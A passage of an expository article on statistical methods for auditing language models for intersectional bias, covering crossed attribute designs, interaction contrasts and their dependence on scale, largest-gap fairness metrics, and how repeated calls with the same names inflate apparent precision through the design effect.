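# Detecting intersectional interaction effects in language model behavior while controlling false positives

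## How language models are audited for bias against combinations of attributes

Large language models, which write text in reply to a written request (the prompt), now help screen job applicants, draft clinical notes and answer questions about health, pay and the law. A model may respond differently to two people who differ only in gender, race or religion. A bias audit is an experiment that measures this difference in responses. The auditor gives the model the same task many times, changes only the identity of the person in the text, and compares the replies.

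Most fairness benchmarks still test one attribute at a time, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*. An intersectional audit tests for interactions between attributes. For example, it measures how far a model's treatment of Muslim women differs from what its treatment of women and its treatment of Muslims would together predict. An interaction is harder to estimate than a gap between two groups. There are also far more interactions to test, so some apparent interactions will arise by chance.

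### The basic audit

The method comes from labour economics. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, each under a randomly chosen name that sounded distinctively White or distinctively African American. Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African American names had to send about 15. Because the names were assigned at random, only the name can explain the gap. In a survey of real workers, a gap in hiring or pay could come from something the employer knew about them but the survey didn't record.

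Researchers can audit a language model in place of an employer. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) told models to act as an emergency physician and gave them short cases. One described "a 38-year-old Black woman" with three hours of sudden flank pain, pacing the room, with blood in her urine. The model had to return a pain score from 0 to 10, a class of painkiller and a one-sentence reason. The researchers then replaced "Black woman" with each of the other combinations of four races and two sexes, keeping every other word the same. A fixed text with a slot like this is called a template. In a second version, they replaced the label with a name, such as Lakisha Washington or Greg Baker. They used two names per group so that the quirks of a single name could not be mistaken for an effect of race.

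They also sent each version several times. A model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Without repeats, an auditor who sees the painkiller change along with the patient's race can't tell whether it would have changed anyway. Young and Matthews call the share of identical prompts that produce different answers the noise floor, and they cite an earlier measurement in which a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. Some auditors reduce the randomness instead. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to zero and used about 6,000 real job postings to vary the prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers.

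Audits measure different outcomes. Gao and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether to call the candidate. Vohra and Ravikiran had five models assess the same applications by rating them from 1 to 5, making yes-or-no decisions, and ranking four candidates side by side. Free text has to be converted into measurements before it can be compared. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, had ChatGPT write letters from 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns, then used software to measure how much of each letter fell into each of 28 word categories. Zhang and colleagues had an evaluator give each reply a bias score from 0 to 100.

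Audit results also depend on how the auditor signals identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier chat history and plain statements of race and gender across 14.8 million prompts. The gap between Black and White users varied in size with the cue and sometimes reversed. A gap measured using names therefore reflects the names chosen as well as the model.

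### Crossing the attributes

To study combinations, the auditor crosses the attributes so that every value of one appears with every value of the others. Each combination is called a cell, so four races and two sexes make eight cells. Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 applicant profiles without names in each of three domains (hiring, lending and medical triage) and paired each profile with 40 names, five for each of their eight cells. This gave 480 applications per domain. Because the same 12 profiles appear in every cell, no group has weaker applicants than another.

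*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) notes that the smallest crossed design, two attributes with two values each, is enough to estimate both the main effects and the interaction between the attributes. A main effect is the change in the output when one attribute changes, averaged over the values of the other.

An auditor of a language model can also generate as many test cases as needed for any combination of attributes, which researchers using data on real people cannot do. Some groups in a population are small, and each added attribute divides them further. Attributes are also often correlated. If most members of a religious minority in a sample are poor, it is hard to separate the effect of religion from that of poverty. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by generating 10,000 fictional Indian personas with six attributes. They drew five independently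 of one another and chose religion to fit caste.

Drawing attributes independently produces some contradictory personas, such as a man described as lesbian, and a model's odd answer about him may be caused by the contradiction. Results from such personas show how a model responds to combinations of labels. How much bias reaches actual Indians also depends on how many people have each combination, which the personas don't reflect.

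### Crenshaw's claim

The argument for examining combinations of attributes comes from American employment law. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, discussed a suit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all of those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff. The court would hear a claim of race discrimination or a claim of sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It responded to the claim of sex discrimination by pointing out that General Motors had hired women for years before 1964, but those women were white. Their hiring record concealed the exclusion of Black women, and any audit that compares women as a whole with men as a whole can miss bias against Black women in the same way.

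Crenshaw concluded that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". An auditor can test this claim almost literally by adding up the separate effects of race and sex and checking whether the combined effect exceeds the total. But this test covers only part of what Crenshaw described. She also wrote that Black women sometimes meet the same discrimination as white women, sometimes the same as Black men, sometimes both together, and sometimes a kind specific to Black women. Only the last of these clearly requires an interaction, so a language model with no interaction may still be biased against Black women. Rahul and colleagues define intersectionality as a departure from the sum, but they call this a working definition rather than the theory's own.

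Another of her cases is an early example of the statistical problem. In a suit against Hughes Helicopters, the court did not let a Black woman represent all women or all Black employees. She had to prove her claim with figures on Black women alone, and there were too few Black women to show a disparity.

Averaging over gender can hide racial gaps that run in opposite directions for women and men. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, now an old model, score résumés from 0 to 100. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, white women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower. Black applicants therefore scored 0.16 points higher than white applicants among women, but 0.30 points lower among men. Averaged over gender, with equal numbers in each cell, Black applicants scored only about 0.07 points lower.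 Testing every combination of attributes does not reveal an interaction if the analysis reports only average gaps. Gao and colleagues collected answers for all four combinations of race and gender, but reported one race gap and one gender gap per model, so readers cannot calculate the interaction.

### A worked example

Take a model that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. The applications are the same in every cell, and over a very long run of replies the mean scores are these:

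| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 70 | 66 |
| Woman | 68 | 61 |

Start from the majority man. Being a woman costs 2 points (70 to 68) and belonging to the minority costs 4 (70 to 66). If the two penalties simply added, a minority woman would score 70 − 2 − 4 = 64. This prediction is the additive baseline. Her actual mean is 61, so the interaction is 61 − 64 = −3. (Adding points is a choice of scale, and with ratios or odds the answer can change.)

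Two single-attribute audits would miss this. Women average 64.5 and men 68, a gap of 3.5 points. Minority applicants average 63.5 and majority applicants 69, a gap of 5.5. A second model with means of 70.75 for majority men, 67.25 for majority women, 65.25 for minority men and 61.75 for minority women would have the same four averages but an interaction of exactly zero. An auditor who measures only these averages cannot distinguish the two models, however much data they collect.

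A real audit collects a finite number of replies, and their scores vary. Suppose the standard deviation within each cell is 10 points and the auditor collects 100 independent replies per cell. The standard error of an estimate is the typical distance by which it misses the true value through chance. For the mean of one cell, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of replies, or 10/√100 = 1 point. The gap between two cells combines the errors of both means, so its standard error is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. The interaction combines all four means (61 − 66 − 68 + 70), so its standard error is √4 = 2 points. The minority man's gap of 4 points is therefore nearly three times its standard error, while the interaction of 3 points is only one and a half times its standard error.

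The p-value converts such a ratio into a probability. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were true, including the hypothesis being tested. Here, that hypothesis is that the effect is zero. Researchers usually set a cut-off of 0.05 beforehand and call a result significant if its p-value is at or below it. Suppose all four sample means happen to equal their true values. The minority gap then has a p-value of about 0.005, but the interaction has a p-value of about 0.13, so the auditor does not report the interaction.

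That is a false negative, because the interaction is real. How often false negatives happen depends on the test's power, which is the chance that it detects a real effect. If minority women instead truly averaged 64, there would be no interaction, but the estimate would still vary around zero with a standard error of 2, and in 5% of audits it would fall more than 3.9 points from zero. An auditor who got −4.2 would compute a p-value of 0.04 and report an interaction that does not exist, which is a false positive.

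Two common misreadings of p-values, both listed by Greenland and colleagues, are particularly harmful in audits. One is to read a p-value of 0.13 as a 13% chance that there is no interaction. The other is to read it as proof that the model has none. In the example, the data are compatible at the 0.05 cut-off with any interaction between about −6.9 and +0.9. A small p-value can also mislead, because it can arise when the replies were not independent or when someone ran many tests and picked out the smallest p-value.

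### How fast the cells multiply

With two attributes of two values each, there is only one interaction to test, so an auditor cannot pick the smallest result from many. Larger audits give many results to choose from. Six attributes with five values each form 15 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 cells, which makes 375 pairwise cells. Groups of three attributes give 2,500 cells, and combinations of all six give 5⁶ = 15,625. Numbers of this size are plausible. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups for a European audit with three two-valued attributes, a three-valued gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, even without age.

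Spread 10,000 replies evenly over the six attributes and each pairwise cell gets 400. Each full combination gets fewer than one.

Auditors can cheaply collect more data from a language model by making more calls. Young and Matthews paid between $0.07 and $6.81 for 3,120 replies from each configuration they reached through the commercial service OpenRouter. At those rates, 100 replies for every one of the 15,625 combinations would cost between about $35 and $3,400. But a hundred replies to one text carry less information than one reply to each of a hundred texts. More data also doesn't reduce the false positives that come from running many tests. If no attributes interact and the auditor tests each of the 375 pairwise cells at the 0.05 cut-off without correcting for the number of tests, about 19 will be significant on average, however many replies each cell holds.

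## What an interaction is and how it depends on the scale

### The difference of differences

The interaction of −3 points in the applicant example is also the difference between two gaps. Among majority applicants, being a woman costs 2 points, and among minority applicants it costs 5 (66 to 61), which is 3 more. The minority penalty works out the same way, at 4 points for men and 7 for women. Statisticians call this quantity the interaction contrast, or the difference of differences. Write m for a cell's mean, with a first subscript of 1 for women and a second subscript of 1 for the minority:

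interaction = (m₁₁ − m₀₁) − (m₁₀ − m₀₀) = m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁ + m₀₀

The formula is symmetric in the two attributes, so it can't show that minority status changes the effect of gender rather than the reverse. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses the same formula for probabilities and calls a positive result super-additive and a negative one sub-additive. A positive result is bad for the group if m is an error rate, for example, but good if m is an applicant's score.

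If either attribute has more than two values, their interaction has more than one contrast. With four races and two sexes, an auditor can compare each of three races with the fourth, which gives three contrasts. Attributes with r and c values have (r − 1)(c − 1) independent contrasts, so two attributes with five values each have 25 cells and 16 independent contrasts. VanderWeele and Knol warn that the result can change size and even sign with the values compared, so a finding that race and sex interact is incomplete unless the auditor states which races were compared.

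Rahul and colleagues do not use a reference group. They start from a cell's mean, subtract the mean of everyone who shares its first value and the mean of everyone who shares its second, and add back the overall mean. For the minority woman this gives 61 − 64.5 − 63.5 + 66.25 = −0.75, a quarter of the earlier figure, from the same data. The other three cells also depart from their predictions by 0.75 points, two upward and one downward, because one unusual cell shifts the averages used to predict the others.

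With three attributes, the three-way interaction is the difference between two two-way interactions. Suppose the original table describes younger applicants, and older ones average 67 (majority men), 64 (majority women), 62 (minority men) and 54 (minority women). The interaction of gender and minority status is −3 among younger applicants and 54 − 62 − 64 + 67 = −5 among older ones, so the three-way interaction is −5 − (−3) = −2.

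That accounts for only part of the older minority woman's shortfall. Subtracting the separate penalties for being a woman (2), a minority member (4) and older (3) from 70 gives a predicted score of 61, but she gets 54. Of the 7-point difference, 3 points come from the interaction of gender and minority status, 1 from gender and age, 1 from minority status and age, and 2 from all three together. An auditor who reports all 7 points as a three-way interaction wrongly includes the 5 that come from pairwise interactions.

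### Gaps and worst groups

People often use "intersectional bias" for any large gap between two cells. The minority woman in the example scores 9 points below the majority man, but 6 of those points are two separate penalties added together. Other models could produce much the same gap without the interaction:

| | Majority man | Majority woman | Minority man | Minority woman | Largest gap | Interaction |
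|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 68 | 66 | 61 | 9 | −3 |
| Model B | 70 | 66 | 65 | 61 | 9 | 0 |
| Model C | 70 | 66 | 64 | 62 | 8 | +2 |

In Model C the minority woman still has the lowest score, but the interaction is in her favour because she loses less than the sum of the two separate penalties.

Several published metrics called "intersectional" measure the largest gap between cells, not an interaction. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) compares the probability of each outcome between every two cells and reports the largest ratio on a logarithmic scale. This score can't reveal an interaction because it is built from two cells, and an interaction takes four to measure. If the numbers in the table were percentages of applicants accepted, Models A and B would get identical scores, since their highest and lowest cells match.

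Another family of metrics, subgroup fairness, multiplies each group's distance from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. Foulds and colleagues object that this hides harm to small groups. In their example, a model gives the favourable outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The minority's weighted score is 0.175 if it makes up 50% of the population but 0.033 if it makes up 5%, even though its members fare equally badly.

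### How a change of scale reverses the sign

So far, "what the separate effects predict" has meant adding points. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a wrong answer, there are at least three reasonable ways to combine two effects, and they can give opposite directions for the interaction.

A hypothetical model answers medical questions wrongly for 2% of majority men, 8% of majority women, 8% of minority men and 20% of minority women. Each attribute alone adds 6 percentage points to the error rate, so adding the two effects predicts 14% for minority women. Each attribute alone also multiplies the error rate by 4, so multiplying the effects predicts 2% × 4 × 4 = 32%. The effects can also be combined using odds, the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error. The odds are 0.020 for majority men and 0.087 for majority women and minority men, a factor of 4.26. Applying that factor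 twice gives odds of 0.37 for minority women, or an error rate of 27%.

| Scale | Predicted for minority women | Observed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 14% | 20% | +6 points |
| Ratio | 32% | 20% | 0.63 times the prediction |
| Log-odds | 27% | 20% | −0.39 |

The last figure is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the observed odds (0.25) to the predicted odds (0.37). Auditors usually work with log-odds because multiplying odds corresponds to adding their logarithms, so the contrast keeps the form m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁ + m₀₀. All three rows are arithmetically correct. Minority women get more wrong answers than adding the two increases predicts, but fewer than multiplying them predicts.

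When each attribute raises the error rate, their combination can show an excess on the probability scale and a shortfall on the ratio scale, but not the reverse. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that if two such effects at least multiply, their combined effect exceeds their sum. Here, any error rate between 14% and 32% for the combination would produce this disagreement.

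Two factors can interact positively on one scale and negatively on another. In a lung cancer study that VanderWeele and Knol use as an example, the risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The combined risk was 3 percentage points above the additive baseline but only 0.78 times what multiplication predicts. VanderWeele and Knol also show that if two factors both affect the outcome, they must interact on the probability scale, the ratio scale or both, so saying that two attributes interact "on some scale" means only that both affect the outcome.

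*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known intersectional audit, shows the same reversal. It tested three commercial systems that label a face as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. IBM's system mislabelled 0.3% of lighter-skinned men, 7.1% of lighter-skinned women, 12.0% of darker-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Adding the separate differences for gender and skin type to the rate for lighter-skinned men predicts an error rate of 18.8% for darker-skinned women, 15.9 points below the observed rate. Doing the same on the log-odds scale predicts 78%, which is above the observed rate, and the interaction contrast is −1.87. Multiplying the ratios predicts an error rate of 284%, which is impossible.

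The negative log-odds figure is sensitive to a single error. Lighter-skinned men made up 30.3% of the sample, or about 385 faces, so IBM's 0.3% error rate for them amounts to one mislabelled face. If the system had mislabelled two, the log-odds contrast would be about −1.3, while the additive contrast would change only from 15.9 to 16.1 points. Microsoft's system mislabelled no lighter-skinned men, so its ratio and log-odds contrasts are undefined. These problems do not weaken the findings of Buolamwini and Gebru, who reported error rates and the gaps between them.

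### Interactions that no rescaling removes

Some interactions survive any change of scale. In the GPT-3.5 résumé scores that An and colleagues collected, the race gap ran in opposite directions for women and men, which makes this a crossing interaction. Stretching or squeezing the scale leaves a higher mean higher, so one race gap stays positive and the other negative, and their difference can't be zero. (This holds for rescaling the cell means. Rescaling each individual score before averaging can occasionally change which mean is higher.)

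An auditor has to check both how the race gap varies by gender and how the gender gap varies by race. In the same data, women outscored men among both white and Black applicants, so the gender gap differs by race only in size.

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, advise formally testing whether a reversal could be due to chance. In Gender Shades, the Face++ system mislabelled 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 0.7% of darker-skinned men, but 6.0% of lighter-skinned women and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. The skin-type gap therefore points in opposite directions for men and women, but the rates among men correspond to about three faces and two, so the reversal is not evidence that the direction really differs. The evidence for an interaction does not depend on that reversal. Skin type made almost no difference for men but a 28.5-point difference for women,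 and the interaction is positive on all three scales: +28.6 points, 6.6 times the multiplied prediction, and +2.2 in log-odds. Face++ shows the clearest interaction of the three systems.

### Floors, ceilings and rounding

Many audits ask for a rating from 1 to 5, and the ends of that scale can create an interaction. Suppose a model could answer in decimals, its underlying assessment of an applicant is 2, and each of two attributes lowers that assessment by 0.7. Either attribute alone gives a rating of 1.3. Both together would give 0.6, but the lowest rating is 1. The contrast is then 1 − 1.3 − 1.3 + 2 = +0.4, so the second penalty looks smaller than the first even though both lower the underlying assessment equally. The top of the scale can cut off part of a combined bonus in the same way.

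Rounding ratings to whole numbers can also make additive effects look like an interaction. Rahul and colleagues give the example of a hidden score of 2.2 to which each of two attributes adds 0.2. Either attribute alone brings the score to 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together bring it to 2.6, which rounds to 3. Only the combination changes the rating, even though the hidden effects are exactly additive. When they rounded simulated answers whose hidden effects were purely additive, at least 660 of 738 pairs of identity values departed from additivity to some degree. On average, only about three pairs departed by enough that their test would probably detect it.

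Variation in replies between runs reduces this problem. If the hidden score varies by about a full step from run to run, the average of many rounded answers closely matches the average hidden score, except near the ends of the scale. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of that variation, so the distortion from rounding remains.

A yes-or-no decision is the coarsest form of rounding. If a model approves every applicant whose hidden score exceeds a threshold, effects that are additive in the score will generally not be additive in the approval rate.

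### Choosing the scale, and when

The best argument for using probabilities is that differences between them show how many people are affected. Suppose the developer of the medical model can remove the effect of minority status for 1,000 users, either men or women. For men, errors would fall from 8% to 2%, preventing 60 wrong answers. For women, they would fall from 20% to 8%, preventing 120. Comparing ratios would instead favor helping men, because minority status multiplies their error rate by 4 and women's by only 2.5. VanderWeele and Knol make this argument with a scarce drug that would cure more people in the group with the smaller ratio. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) notes that by 2007 the STROBE statement, a reporting guideline for epidemiology, already described a consensus for using the additive scale in public-health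 and clinical decisions.

American employment practice supports the use of ratios. Under the "80% rule", which Foulds and colleagues took as their starting point, a disadvantaged group's rate of a favourable outcome is evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of an advantaged group's. But the direction of an interaction measured with ratios can depend on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. The medical model's accuracy for the four groups is 98%, 92%, 92% and 80%. Multiplying the ratios predicts 86% accuracy for minority women, so their actual 80% is worse than predicted. The same calculation using wrong answers predicts a 32% error rate, so their actual 20% is better than predicted.

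Log-odds avoid this because swapping success and failure only changes the sign of every number. Predictions from a log-odds model also stay between 0% and 100%. The objection is that few readers can say what a contrast of −0.39 means in practice.

Another argument for ratios and odds is that effects may be more stable on those scales. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 125 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier trials). Treatment effects varied significantly between trials in 47% of the meta-analyses when measured as differences in probability, and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) offers theoretical support for this pattern. If the pattern also holds for language models, an interaction on the log-odds scale would be rarer and more informative. However, VanderWeele and Knol caution that the tests may have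 had less power on the odds scale. Medical trials are also weak evidence about how language models respond to names.

Researchers often choose the scale for convenience. VanderWeele and Knol report that in a sample of 75 epidemiological studies, 61% assessed some interaction but only one reported an additive measure, probably because standard software for yes-or-no outcomes gives an odds-based measure. For an audit of harm to users, differences in probability are the better default, supplemented by log-odds when rates are close to 0% or 100%.

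The auditor should name one main scale before seeing any results. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines a separate no-interaction condition for each scale, so the null hypothesis depends on the scale. An auditor who tests on every scale and then picks one could report the medical model as either compounding disadvantage or softening it. Publishing the rate in every cell lets readers calculate the interaction on the other scales.

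### Why "worse than each attribute alone" is not enough

According to Rahul and colleagues, audits of language models commonly use a simpler rule, calling a combination intersectional when it fares worse than each of its attributes alone. Two ordinary penalties are enough to satisfy this single-attribute criterion. In Model B above, the minority woman's 61 is below both the majority woman's 66 and the minority man's 65, even though the attributes do not interact.

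The problem is less obvious when an audit measures several outcomes at once. Rahul and colleagues imagine a model that rates the anxiety and depression of people described to it. Compared with a Hindu man, it rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, it rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. Her distance from the Hindu man is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which exceeds both 3 and 4, so the criterion flags her.

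Their Proposition 3.1 states exactly when this happens. Treat each attribute's effect as an arrow, u or v, whose length is the size of the effect and whose direction shows which outcomes move. Call the longer one u. If the effects add, the combination sits at u + v, and the criterion flags it when the length of u + v exceeds the length of u. Squaring both lengths and subtracting gives

|u + v|² − |u|² = |v|² + 2(u · v)

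where u · v, the dot product, equals |u| × |v| × cos θ, and θ is the angle between the arrows. The right-hand side is positive when cos θ is greater than −|v| / (2|u|). For arrows of equal length that means cos θ > −½, or an angle below 120 degrees. For lengths of 4 and 3 the limit is about 112 degrees, and it approaches 90 as the shorter arrow shrinks. Arrows at a right angle or less always pass. With many outcomes, two unrelated arrows tend to be nearly perpendicular, so an audit with a long questionnaire should expect most additive combinations to satisfy the criterion. (On simulated data with no interactions, the criterion paired with a common significance test still flagged about 66 of 738 combinations.)

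The criterion also misses real interactions. Suppose being a woman lowers a score by 4 points and belonging to a minority raises it by 3. Adding these effects predicts that minority women lose 1 point. If they actually lose 3, the interaction is −2, but they are still better off than majority women, who lose 4, so the criterion does not flag them. A stricter significance test would not help, because the criterion compares the combination with the wrong baseline.

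### Do fairness metrics respond to interactions?

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested the largest-gap metrics on simulated loan decisions with biases they had set. The applicants were of two genders and two races. The five scenarios, with 10,000 cases each, were no bias, bias on one attribute, additive bias on both, a pure interaction, and additive bias combined with an interaction. Four metrics were all near zero without bias. Their scores were higher for bias on one attribute, higher again for the pure interaction, then for additive bias, and highest for the combined scenario. They conclude that the metrics respond more to additive bias than to interactions.

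That ranking could reflect how strong they made each bias. The coefficients in their decision rule were 2.00 for the single attribute, 0.85 and 0.90 for the additive scenario, and 2.00 for the pure interaction, so the totals in the most affected cell are 2.00, 1.75 and 2.00. If these coefficients were the only source of bias, a metric that compares the best cell with the worst should score the additive scenario lowest and the other two equally, whatever the shape of the approval rule. The published order is different, so something else must contribute. In their equations, gender and race can also affect education, income and the loan terms, but the paper's parameter tables don't list the strength of those effects. Without scenarios matched for the overall size of the disparity, we can't use the ranking to separate the effect of the kind of bias from the effect of its amount.

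Chance may also explain the pattern, because Kanubala and Valera generated each dataset with a single random seed. With about 2,500 cases per cell, the standard error of a gap between two approval rates is up to 1.4 percentage points. Their chart rescales every metric to run from 0 to 1, so readers cannot tell whether neighbouring scenarios differ by more than that. In separate runs, the metrics rose steadily as either kind of bias grew stronger, so noise probably does not explain the whole pattern. Repeating the simulation with a few hundred seeds would show how much of it is due to chance.

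Kanubala and Valera define an interaction as a contrast in approval probabilities, but they set the biases on a hidden score and then apply a cut-off to get a yes-or-no outcome. Their "additive" scenario therefore need not be additive in approval probabilities. For example, suppose the approval probability follows a smooth S-shaped (logistic) curve. If 50% of the reference group is approved, their additive coefficients give the other three groups approval rates of 70%, 71% and 85%, which is an interaction of −6 points. If 10% of the reference group is approved, the same coefficients give an interaction of +7 points.

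The paper's "pure interaction" example doesn't meet its own definition, which requires each attribute to have no average effect. On the same curve, again starting from 50%, the coefficients leave three cells at 50% and raise the fourth to 88%, which gives gender and race an average effect of 19 points each. To meet the definition, the effect of each attribute would have to reverse depending on the other, with approval rates such as 60%, 40%, 40% and 60%.

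Their broader conclusion, that these metrics do not distinguish additive bias from interactions, holds regardless of the simulation, because Models A and B are enough to prove it for any metric that uses only the best and worst cells. The claim that additive bias produces higher scores is true of these five datasets but may not be true of others.

### Additive harm and the wider theory

One defense of the largest-gap metrics is that additive penalties also harm people. The minority woman scores 61 in both Model A and Model B, so she misses an interview cut-off of 65 in either case. Foulds and colleagues designed their metric to protect every combination of attributes from unequal outcomes, whatever the cause, and ignoring the interaction is not a defect for that purpose. Distinguishing additive effects from interactions matters more for diagnosis. Removing the separate gender and minority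 penalties would close the whole gap in Model B but leave 3 points in Model A. Rahul and colleagues point out that an interaction is not in itself a harm, since its effect on people depends on the outcome and the setting.

Intersectionality theory also covers more than any contrast can test. Foulds and colleagues describe it as an account of how systems such as racism, sexism and poverty interlock, and they stress that differences in apparent merit often result from those systems. An audit that gives every applicant the same résumé removes these differences, so it can show that a model treats equal résumés equally, but not whether the model is fair to people whose résumés are weaker because of earlier discrimination. Kanubala and Valera add that the theory concerns qualitatively distinct experiences. For example, a model might apply a stereotype only to Muslim women, and a competence score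 from 0 to 100 could miss it.

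## What counts as one observation in an audit

The standard errors in the applicant example assume 100 independent replies per cell, which real audits rarely have. If an auditor sends one prompt 1,000 times, all 1,000 replies respond to the same name, job and wording, so any quirk in that text affects every reply. A million model calls can therefore provide only as much information as a few dozen independent observations.

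### Where the variation comes from

| Source | Example | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The same prompt gets a score of 66, then 71 | More calls per prompt |
| Name | One name scores far below others in its cell | More names per cell |
| Base profile | Minority women do unusually badly with one particular résumé | More profiles |
| Template | A different wording of the request changes the gap | More templates |
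| Model version | The provider changes the model during the audit | More versions |

Repeating a prompt reduces only the sampling noise, and some audits have almost none. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, recorded the probability of a "Yes" instead of sampling an answer. In a test run of 200 prompts, that probability had a standard deviation of about 0.000004. With so little noise, sending the same prompt a thousand times adds almost no information beyond sending it once.

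The value of repeats depends on how much the prompts differ. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) measured this for chatbots that recommend brands. Its reliability score is the share of the variation in five-run averages that reflects real differences between prompts. The score was 0.96 for 250 distinct questions, so one or two runs of each would have been enough. For five versions of a single question, it was 0.27, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.52. These numbers need some caution because Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method, and the paper's second version withdrew results that came from synthetic data.

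Changes to the model are harder to notice because, as Żatuchin points out, a provider can alter the infrastructure behind a model without changing its version number. If an auditor runs all the prompts about women on Monday and all those about men on Friday, a change on Wednesday will look like a gender gap. Randomizing the order of the prompts prevents this, though the results still apply only to the versions tested.

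### The design effect

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much replies with the same name resemble each other. It is the share of the total variance that lies between names. If an auditor makes m calls for each name, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The effective sample size is the number of calls divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information as the calls.

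Take 20 names with 1,000 calls each and an ICC of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, so the 20,000 calls are worth about 393 independent ones. Raising the total to a million calls barely helps:

| ICC | Effective sample size, 20,000 calls | Effective sample size, 1,000,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,820 | 1,996 |
| 0.05 | 393 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |

The variance of the overall average is the variance between names divided by the number of names, plus the remaining variance divided by the total number of calls. Extra calls with the same names shrink only the second term, so the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of names divided by the intraclass correlation (ICC), however many calls the auditor makes.

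Suppose the 20 names are spread over the four cells of the applicant example, five to a cell, giving each cell 5,000 calls. With a standard deviation of 10, the interaction has a standard error of 0.28 points if the calculation ignores differences between names. With an ICC of 0.05, the true standard error is 2.02, almost the same as in the original example with 100 independent replies per cell. An auditor who used 0.28 would report an interaction in about 78% of audits of a model that had none.

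Each template or base profile normally appears in every cell, so a template that lowers all four means equally has no effect on the interaction. But the interaction changes if minority women do especially badly in a particular template, so the variation that matters is how much the interaction differs between templates.

### How one name becomes an interaction

A name's own effect on scores does not cancel out of the interaction estimate, because each name belongs to a single cell. Suppose the model's scores are exactly additive, so that minority women should average 64. Four of the five names in their cell do score 64, but the fifth scores 49, perhaps because it is rare or belongs to a notorious public figure. The cell's mean falls to 61 and the auditor finds an interaction of −3, although the model does not generally score minority women below the additive prediction. Repeating calls with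 the same names makes this false finding look more certain. With only one name per cell, no analysis could separate the name's effect from the interaction.

Names also differ in how clearly they signal identity. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) combined first names suggested by a language model with common surnames, then asked people which race and gender most people would associate with each full name. The answers matched the intended race for all the white and Asian names but for only 58% of the Black names. They matched the intended gender for only 39% of the non-binary names, even though the text included pronouns. If names are more ambiguous in one cell than in another, a difference between the cells' results may reflect that ambiguity.

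The claim that "the model penalises minority women" also covers people whose names were not in the audit, so the names are a sample and the standard error has to include the variation between them. Treating the names as fixed is a mistake unless the claim is about these 20 names alone, in which case a quirk of one name is part of the effect being measured.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction for ordinary benchmarks. Its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), evaluates 22 models on three benchmarks. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy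 but not in generalized accuracy. The summary recommends that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they are estimating, use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

### Averaging before testing

The simplest remedy is to reduce the data to one number per name:

1. Average all the calls for each name, which turns 20,000 scores into 20.
2. Average the five names in each cell and calculate the interaction from the four cell means.
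3. Estimate the standard error from the spread of the name averages within cells.
4. Test the result with 20 − 4 = 16 degrees of freedom, which raises the cut-off from 1.96 standard errors to 2.12.

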